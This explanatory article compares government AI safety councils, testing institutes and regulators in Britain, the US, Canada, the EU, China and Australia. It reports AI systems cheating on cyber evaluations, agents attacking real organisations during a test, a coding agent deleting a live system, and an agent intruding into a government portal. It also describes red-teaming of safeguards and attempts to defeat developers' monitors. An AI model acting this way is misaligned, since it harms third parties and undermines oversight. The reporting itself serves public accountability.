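# Government safety councils for advanced AI: mandate, expertise and the monitoring of fast-spreading systems

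## What a government AI safety body is and what it can be asked to do

A government AI safety body is a council, institute, task force, panel or regulator that a government, or a group of governments, assigns to judge the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Nearly all were created in 2023 or later. They have little in common beyond that task, and the word "council" or "institute" in a body's name is a poor guide to what kind of body it is. One consists of ten researchers who meet by video every couple of months, while another can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover.

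These bodies focus mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. They are general-purpose because a single large neural network, trained on an enormous body of text, code and images, can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others offer such models to the public as chat services and to other firms as components for their own products. Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Developers find out by testing, and sometimes discover further capabilities after release. Banks, schools and hospitals also use the same model at the same time, so no single ministry sees all of its uses.

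With an older technology, a government can rely on the maker's tests and on decades of accident records. Advanced AI has a short record, and the company that makes a model knows the most about it but also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in 2023 that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, such as that of weapons scientists with security clearances, who can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would help an attacker. And a minister who must decide over a weekend whether a new model endangers the power grid will want government staff who have already tested it.

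### From Bletchley to the renamings

Britain was the first to act, setting up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. These two set the pattern for what people now call an AI safety institute, a state-backed technical organisation that tests advanced models and advises government, usually without power to give orders. Japan followed in February 2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May a group of governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. Access to models was already contentious, as many companies in the spring of 2024 had still not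 let government testers examine their most advanced models before release.

Both founding governments renamed their institutes in 2025. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, which observers took as a sign that it would leave subjects such as algorithmic bias alone. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) presented as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The Department of Commerce also assigned it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for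 Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and testing has continued under each name.

### Who sits on the body, and whom they answer to

Institutes are one of five forms that a government AI safety body can take. An expert advisory council consists of outsiders, mostly part-time, who answer to the minister or head of government who appoints them. The members of a council of ministers or officials already hold public office and bring their departments' powers with them. A technical institute employs scientists and engineers full-time inside a ministry or agency. A regulator also employs officials, but it has legal power to set or enforce rules, demand information and penalise breaches, and it answers to the courts as well as to a government. An international scientific panel, such as the one the UN General Assembly created in 2025, draws researchers from many countries and reports to all their governments.

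Canada's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which the government launched in February 2025, is a fairly pure expert council. The ministry that runs it, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, sets out the rules in *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. The industry minister appoints members for two years, renewable once, and picks the chair, currently the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Members advise the minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on new research, emerging risks, standards and the institute's priorities. They are unpaid and meet every six to eight weeks, usually by videoconference.

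Two of the group's rules affect how independent its advice can be. The ministry acts as secretariat and may direct the programme of work, and both it and the group must approve any report before publication. Members must speak for themselves, not their employers, and must step aside when they have a conflict of interest, and the minutes must record it. The second rule matters because three of the ten members hold posts at Google, its subsidiary DeepMind or Meta, according to their published biographies. It would be hard to find ten people who understand frontier models and have no such ties.

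Canada has since added a council closer to the top of government. In Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Mark Carney named 13 members, again including Bengio. They will advise on faster adoption, "national champions" and domestic computing infrastructure, as well as on making AI safer. Ministers stay accountable for every decision. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the new council will build on the older advisory bodies, not replace them.

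An advisory council lasts only as long as somebody in office wants it. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board to advise its secretary on AI in critical infrastructure such as transport. The department's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), limited the board to duties that were "solely advisory in nature". The board could have up to 35 members plus the secretary, who chaired it without a vote and could dismiss any of the others at will. Because the subject was sensitive, the secretary also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such committees to meet in public.

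The board started with 22 members. SecurityWeek reported that corporate executives dominated it, including the heads of Adobe, IBM, Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's cloud division. The board also included civil rights advocates, the Stanford AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, a governor and a mayor, but no one from the social media companies Meta and X. These executives know a lot about running infrastructure, but several of them also sold the technology they were to advise on.

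The board lasted less than eleven months. On January 20, 2025, the day the administration changed, the acting secretary ended every membership on every advisory committee in the department. Nine days later, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter of protest that called the move "brash and shortsighted" because no qualified replacements were ready. The department then abolished the board and seven other bodies, effective March 7, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). Congress did not vote on either step. The secretary had created the board under a general power to set up committees, and a later secretary used the same section of the law to end it.

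Singapore's National AI Council has the opposite strengths. Its seven members can get a rule changed if they agree that it should be. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced the council in his budget speech of February 12, 2026, and chairs it. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) lists the other members as the deputy prime minister and the ministers responsible for health, digital development, manpower, national development and transport. The council is to give strategic direction, commission "AI Missions" in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, and "unlock regulations and resources".

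Singapore's council is only partly a safety body, and its brief leans towards growth. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists ten priorities that support the council's work, of which one is chiefly about governance, testing and safety. The ministers also lack a technical view of their own, which Singapore gets from a separate safety institute at Nanyang Technological University.

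Other ministerial councils vary just as widely. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Malta's Office of the Prime Minister announced an AI Governance Council in July 2026. It consists of civil servants and oversees only the AI systems that the public administration uses.

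### Five tasks and what they cost

A mandate can include up to five tasks: advising, testing models, monitoring their use, setting rules and enforcing them. These tasks require very different information, staff and legal authority, and a body can't carry out a task if the government doesn't provide what it requires.

An advisory body needs few resources and no legal power. It can rely on published research, briefings from officials and what its members learn in their day jobs. A few civil servants are enough to staff it; Carney's council has a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. But an adviser with no right to information knows only what a developer chooses to disclose about an unreleased model.

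A tester needs the model itself, ideally some weeks before release and in more than one version, because a copy without safeguards gives a better idea of what a determined misuser could extract. The work also requires engineers who can build the tests, a good deal of computing power and, for weapons questions, people with clearances. A law is not strictly necessary, because a company can give a safety body access to a model or to information under a voluntary agreement, though it may withdraw that access. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* rests on such agreements and directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A tester needs nobody's consent to assess an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it. CAISSI could assess GLM-5.2 because the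 Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights.

Monitoring use requires different expertise. It relies on the number of active users (distinct people who use a service in a week or a month), what they use it for, and incident reports, which are notices to a public body that a system has caused harm or behaved dangerously. Companies have some of this information in their logs. The rest is held by hospitals, police, schools and families, who may not know that a chatbot played any part. A monitoring body therefore needs statisticians and public health researchers more than machine-learning engineers. It also needs a legal right to regular figures from companies, and clear privacy rules on what it may do with records of private conversations. Few mandates include all of this. CAISSI is to assess the adoption of foreign systems and the security risks of using them, but none of its listed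 functions concerns harm to the users of American systems.

A government AI safety body can set voluntary standards or binding rules. NIST helps industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST, CAISSI has published draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", roughly the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task. Writing voluntary standards and guidance takes technical skill and patience with committees. A binding rule requires a legislature that has delegated the power to make it, lawyers who can draft it, and enough information about the whole industry to know what compliance would cost.

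Enforcement is the most demanding of the five. The body's evidence has to survive an appeal by a company with excellent lawyers, so it needs investigators, a right to demand documents and inspect models, and penalties large enough to matter to very rich firms. These are statutory powers, which a legislature grants and a company cannot lawfully refuse.

The tasks also conflict. A company may show a tester less of its unfinished model if the tester's notes can become evidence in a penalty case. But a tester who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to soften bad news. Much of the disagreement over what form a safety body should take is about which of these risks is more serious.

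### Before release and after it

Pre-release testing and post-release monitoring cover different things, so neither can replace the other. Before a developer offers a model to the public, testers evaluate its capabilities and safeguards by running a list of tasks on a fixed version by a deadline. After release, monitors collect information on how a population uses the system and what harm it does. Both the system and that population keep changing as developers update the model, add tools to it and sell it to new groups of users.

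Suppose that a chat service responds dangerously to a person in distress once in every million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 trial conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, it happens about 100 times a day. Testing will probably miss a harm this rare, so finding it depends on monitoring that counts both the cases and the conversations. Testers can improve their odds by deliberately searching for the dangerous response, but only if they have already thought of it.

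Other harms need to be assessed before a model is released. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the first sign of misuse might be an epidemic, so it makes no sense to wait for data on use. This is especially true of open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them or see how they are used. A government concerned mainly with weapons will therefore want early access to models and scientists with security clearances, while one concerned mainly with teenagers' use of chatbots will want data from companies and a way to get reports from hospitals.

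### The main bodies side by side

In the table, "legal basis" means the act that created a body or gives it its powers, and "powers" means what it can require of others.

| Body | Form | Legal basis | Tasks | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group (Canada) | Expert advisory council | Ministerial terms of reference | Advise | None |
| Prime Minister's National Council on AI (Canada) | Expert advisory council | Prime minister's decision | Advise | None |
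| National AI Council (Singapore) | Council of ministers | Government decision | Set strategy, commission projects, ease rules | Those that members hold as ministers |
| AI Governance Council (Malta) | Council of officials | Decision of the head of the civil service | Monitor use and set standards inside government | Over public bodies only |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Technical institute | Government decision; part of a ministry | Test, advise | None over companies; access by agreement |
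| CAISSI (US) | Technical institute | Commerce Department decision; part of NIST | Test, advise, help write voluntary standards | None over companies; access by agreement |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Technical institute | Government decision; part of a ministry | Research, advise | None over companies |
| AI Office (EU) | Regulator | EU AI Act | Test, monitor, help set rules, enforce | Demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
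| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | International scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Advise | None |

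## The case for an expert institute that tests by agreement

Britain founded its institute on the idea that a government cannot make good rules for a technology it does not understand. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the job of informing policy at home and abroad and providing technical tools for regulation, but not the power to demand a model or block a release. Defenders of this arrangement support withholding these powers because they think an institute that had them would learn less.

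Supporters of testing by agreement argue mainly that a company will show more to an official who can't fine it. Shortly before a release, a developer has half-finished safeguards, records of tests that went badly and versions of the model that will follow almost any instruction. If a visiting official can fine the company, its lawyers will decide what the official sees and hand over only what the law requires. With an official who can only offer advice, engineers can show the parts that don't work and ask for help.

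The UK institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 fits this account. OpenAI gave the institute unpublished prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed and a view into its internal safety monitoring, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a summary of OpenAI's post. But nobody knows how much of this OpenAI would have shown a regulator, and developers have other reasons to cooperate. Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, credited government testers with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how).

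Defenders also expect a research body to hire better people than a regulator would. Somebody who can find a new way around a frontier model's safeguards can earn much more in industry, so a government has to offer interesting problems and early access to unreleased models instead. Most researchers would probably find preparing evidence for a tribunal less attractive. In February 2024, three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had two dozen researchers with over 165 years of combined experience, or about seven years each. That is quick hiring for a government, though a new regulator with the same money and subject might have managed it too.

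The argument from flexibility has better evidence behind it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists posts that show how its methods have changed. In September 2024 staff were writing up lessons from question-and-answer tests, in which software marks a model's answers to hundreds of questions. By July 2026 they had staged attacks on simulated company networks, checked whether models would sabotage safety research and tried to defeat the monitors that AI companies run over their own systems. None of this required a change in the law. A regulator might also have avoided new legislation by keeping its test methods in guidance, but guidance often goes through public consultation, and a company that stands to lose money over a test has reason to oppose every revision.

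### The steps of an evaluation

In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on evaluating systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general capability, because it would learn most from them about where the technology was going.

The developer and the institute then need an agreement. This is often a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends but normally can't be enforced in court by either. They must decide which versions of the model the testers will get, for how long, and who may see the results. The UK institute has access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

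What testers can find out depends on the access they have. If they use the model as a customer would, with its safeguards running, they can measure how hard those safeguards are to get past. The safeguards include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block some of them. To find out the worst the model could do, testers need a version without safeguards, and if the model is closed, only the developer can supply it. Developers frequently do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic also gave British and American testers access at various stages of development, so they could keep testing as its systems changed.

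Test results are less precise when the testers have poorer access. When the two governments' institutes examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, its hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall ability therefore rested on a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

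Testers then set the model tasks, and the results depend partly on how much computing they pay for. The Last Ones, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute found that models kept getting further as it let them process more text, up to the 100 million tokens (fragments of words) it tried. So a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped too soon. A high score can also mislead. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached an answer before counting it.

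The work is also dangerous. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach targets by tampering with software or services they rely on. The institute has since changed the security of its test environment and acknowledges that work remains.

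The results go mainly to governments and developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states that the aims are to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Developers need the technical details of each weakness, preferably early enough to change the product, while ministers need a judgement of the risk. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the published evidence will inform policy decisions and guide the government's collaboration with developers. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

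The public learns least, partly because a full account could expose trade secrets or teach readers the attack. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an early profile, counted only two detailed published evaluations, alongside pooled results for 22 models that the institute did not name. Those results still showed that every model was vulnerable. Across 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and get models to perform illicit tasks, the institute identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts. By December 2025, when its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

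### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the institute published an unusually full account of a single test. It had run three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone.

The history of the range shows how quickly such tests become too easy for new models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, whose network is small and weakly defended. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute then designed several tougher ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test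 in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

Earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not. Its designers worked through the likely threats to a company network and followed many of the practices that defenders recommend, so they could not know in advance that a way in existed. If every model had failed, the institute would have had trouble telling whether the models were weak or the network was sound.

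GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

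Three features of the test made the models' task easier. One was that the institute had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released product. This was a deliberate and sensible choice for measuring the worst case, because safeguards can fail. In February 2026 the institute had described an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems. The results come closest to showing what an attacker could do with such a technique or a stolen model.

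The network also had no active defenders, which matters more for predicting real break-ins. A real company's security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out, and a model that had to avoid detection might be slower or fail. An earlier description of the AI Security Institute's ranges mentions the same gap and the lack of any penalty for setting off alarms.

The third feature was a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The error makes it harder to say how the models would have done from the intended starting point, but it doesn't explain the gap between them and GPT-5.6 Sol if all three had the same head start. The number of runs is a smaller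 concern, because twelve successes in twelve attempts would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78% on this network, though they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

The institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale. This gave ministers a second opinion from people with no product to sell. The NCSC used the occasion to tell organisations to reassess their resilience. They can do that whether or not OpenAI changes anything, so an institute's findings can reduce harm even when the developer ignores them.

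The timeline makes voluntary testing look less effective. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model within days, and the government's results became public about two weeks after the launch. If the new model had been as slow as its predecessor, one typical run would have taken nearly half of the four days of testing.

### CAISI and the Asian institutes

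The American institute works in much the same way but focuses on national security. It has had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, bringing the number of developers it works with to five. The older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five agreements cover work before and after release and allow testing in classified environments.

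By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is a large number for a body that cannot demand anything, and it is good evidence that companies will submit models for testing without a law requiring it. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the testing, because NIST did not break the total down by how long the testers had, what access they got or what they found.

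CAISI's mandate also covers models whose makers have not signed agreements with it. NIST directs it to assess foreign adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) and other covert malicious behaviour. The UK institute also evaluates foreign models, but its mandate is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risk and does not include protecting the national industry from foreign rules.

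CAISI's lack of power over companies may have helped it survive the change of administration in 2025. The new administration took office hostile to AI regulation, but it could keep CAISI because CAISI did not regulate anyone. People who followed CAISI expected a turn from safety to acceleration, Axios reported, yet the testing continued.

Japan set up its institute within a public agency for information technology, and much of the institute's early work went into guides for companies on how to evaluate and attack their own systems. This work requires no access to unreleased models, and it suits a country whose companies mostly build on models from abroad. South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded electronics laboratory in November 2024 and later provided for such an institute in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. A minister therefore cannot remove the institute's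 legal basis with a notice. The science ministry holds the power to fine companies, which keeps testing separate from enforcement.

### A finding that binds nobody

A company can read an institute's report and release the model unchanged. It can also supply a weaker version, allow four days for testing when the testers want four weeks, or end the agreement. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security nonprofit, made a related complaint about the American arrangements. He told Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, that his group had identified 23 security risks inside the closed part of frontier models, where only the vendor can manage them. McGraw wanted regulators to open that part to scrutiny and feared that the industry would end up policing itself.

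Defenders reply that companies do act on what the institutes find, and the best-documented case supports them. Between May and August 2025, the UK institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to LLMBase's summary, this produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, tighter enforcement of OpenAI's usage policies and new training for its classifiers. Testers and engineers worked in quick rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before public deployment.

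CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that government researchers had found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the joint work with concrete security improvements at both companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) claims more broadly that the institute helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used.

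All of these accounts come from companies and governments that want the partnership to look useful. Still, the OpenAI case is specific enough to take seriously, and in it the institute's findings changed what the company released. But the two sides wanted the same thing. A developer is usually glad to learn of a hole in its safeguards before an attacker does, and fixing it is cheap compared with building the model. None of the accounts describes a company postponing a release for months or cancelling it because of an institute's finding. That would be a much harder test of voluntary cooperation, because the company would give up revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival.

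The institutes' defenders reply that stopping a release was never the institute's job. Ministers and legislatures can compel companies, but they will do it badly unless somebody has first measured what the models can do. Any licensing system would need the same testers, ranges and methods. The defenders conclude that a government should build the institute first and let it establish what is worth requiring by law.

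The institute would miss some risks even if every company obeyed it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent selected deleting and rebuilding the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. The outage arose from the combination of a working model, a particular task and the agent's permissions. A regulator that relied on the same pre-release tests would probably have missed this risk too.

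The defenders' division of labour works only if ministers have the time and power to act on what the testers find. In November 2026, ministers had a few days between the end of the institute's test and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute had no authority to make OpenAI wait.

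## The case for a regulator with legal powers

Supporters of a regulator conclude from those few days in November 2026 that someone in government should have been able to make OpenAI wait before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. They object that OpenAI decided alone, although most of the people a bad decision would hurt had no say. They can hold this view without thinking the release was a mistake.

An institute can use tests to estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but testing can't settle how much extra risk to hospitals is acceptable in return for faster drug research. The answer depends on what people value and on who bears the losses. A developer is badly placed to decide, because it collects the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. Governments already decide how safe aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must be, and voters can remove a government that gets it wrong. British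 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the same view of AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writing that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

The rest of the argument is that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. The committee called the institute's work invaluable, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also obliges nobody to act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, has made the same case more forcefully. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote that voluntary commitments to openness reach "only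 as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits.

At least one large developer now accepts part of the case for a regulator with legal powers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft already lets the British and American institutes test its models, so a legal requirement would probably add little to its burden, and its rivals would have to accept the same terms.

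A regulator can punish a company for withholding an embarrassing result, whereas a company that withholds one from a voluntary testing institute normally breaks no law. Defenders of voluntary testing expect companies to show less to an official who can fine them, and they may be right about what companies share informally. Europe has only just begun to collect evidence on which effect is larger.

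### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grants the fullest set of such powers now in force. The powers formally belong to the European Commission, but the staff of its AI Office supervise general-purpose models under the Act.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also keep technical documentation, though many open-weight models are exempt. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate others on grounds that include the number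 of users.

If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, a conversation with the company before any formal step. The Commission can then demand documents. If these are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. It may also run an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk when nobody suspects a breach.

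At the end of this process the Commission can require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that breaks the rules, sends false information or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act also gives outsiders a way to prompt an investigation. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can, but doesn't have to, respond with any of the powers above. If the panel needs information that only the developer has, it can ask the Commission to demand it. Canada's advisory group, which has a fairly similar membership,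 has no such route.

The AI Board has less power than its name suggests. Each member state has one representative on it, and its main job is to keep 27 countries applying the law in roughly the same way. The AI Office consults the board before evaluating a model, but the board cannot order or veto an evaluation.

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow these rules since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission still lacked enforcement powers under the AI Act in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot. It relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

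Those powers are four months old and too new to judge. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and a court case may follow. The real test will be a dispute in which a large developer refuses to change a profitable model, and a final judgment could take years.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The amendment did not change the date when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin. So the AI Office can now act against the maker of a frontier model, while a company that uses such a model to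 reject job applicants has another year before the main rules apply to it.

Even with these powers, the EU would not have made OpenAI wait in November, because the Act doesn't require permission to release a model. OpenAI and most other large developers, though not Meta, have signed a code of practice for complying with the Act, under which they give the AI Office a safety report at about the time of release. By the time the Commission had OpenAI's own account of GPT-6.2 Astra and could order changes or a recall, customers would already have been using the model.

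### China's filing system

China requires clearance before release for public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, the company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice the requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. A service can't lawfully launch until it has completed the process, although the Chinese term translates as "filing", which suggests that the company only has to hand in a form.

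The company submits a self-assessment of the service's security, its terms of use, its rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. A provincial office reviews the file first, then the national regulator does. A technical standard from February 2024 sets the requirements for the self-assessment. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and the question bank at least 2,000 questions. When assessors draw 1,000 of those questions, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90%. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

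The last refusal rule is sensible, because a developer could otherwise pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything. But the standard was written mainly to control the content that services produce. Its 31 listed risks begin with content that offends "core socialist values" and go on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The question bank does not measure a model's ability to break into a company network, which has taken up much of the British institute's time. The Interim Measures also do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

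China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Chinese developers produced some of the world's best open-weight models over the same period, which is good evidence against the claim that requiring approval before release must stop an industry from growing. The record is weaker evidence of safety, because a service can pass while giving unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions, and a test of that size is unlikely to reveal the rarer dangers that worry Western institutes.

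### Westminster and Canberra

Britain has no general law on frontier AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out what it thinks is missing on November 18, 2026. The committee, whose members come from three parties, found ten gaps:

1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
2. no statutory power to get access to models;
3. no independent check on what companies claim about safety;
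4. too little control over training, containment and the use of unreleased models inside companies;
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no compulsory incident reports;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models;
9. inadequate liability and redress for people who suffer harm;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

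A regulator could close most of these gaps if Parliament gave it the right to inspect models, demand evidence and stop a deployment. But it could not close the first gap alone, because if ministers never say how much risk is acceptable, the regulator's staff will have to decide. The argument from democratic accountability would then count against the regulator as well as the companies.

The committee thinks a regulator would not be enough without other measures. It wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, which would let officials act against dangers that no specific rule covers. It also suggests targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It thinks each measure has limits on its own and that the government should explain how they would fit together.

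However, the MPs also credit the AI Security Institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent, and say that both must be protected. Giving the institute the power to halt a release might put that cooperation at risk. Giving enforcement to a separate regulator would avoid this, but the regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to know when the institute's findings call for an order. The government has not adopted the recommendations, and a select committee can't force it to.

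Australia's government has promised to go further. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The plan followed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government Medicare statistics portal, which OpenAI took three months to report. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and quickly tell the government about incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. There would be fines, but the government had not said how large, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

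Albanese's description of Australia as "the first mover in this space" is an overstatement, because the Commission's powers had come into force three months earlier. But Australia does have some experience regulating foreign technology companies. It appointed an online safety commissioner in 2015, and since December 2025 that office has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 against companies based overseas.

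### Amodei's outline for Congress

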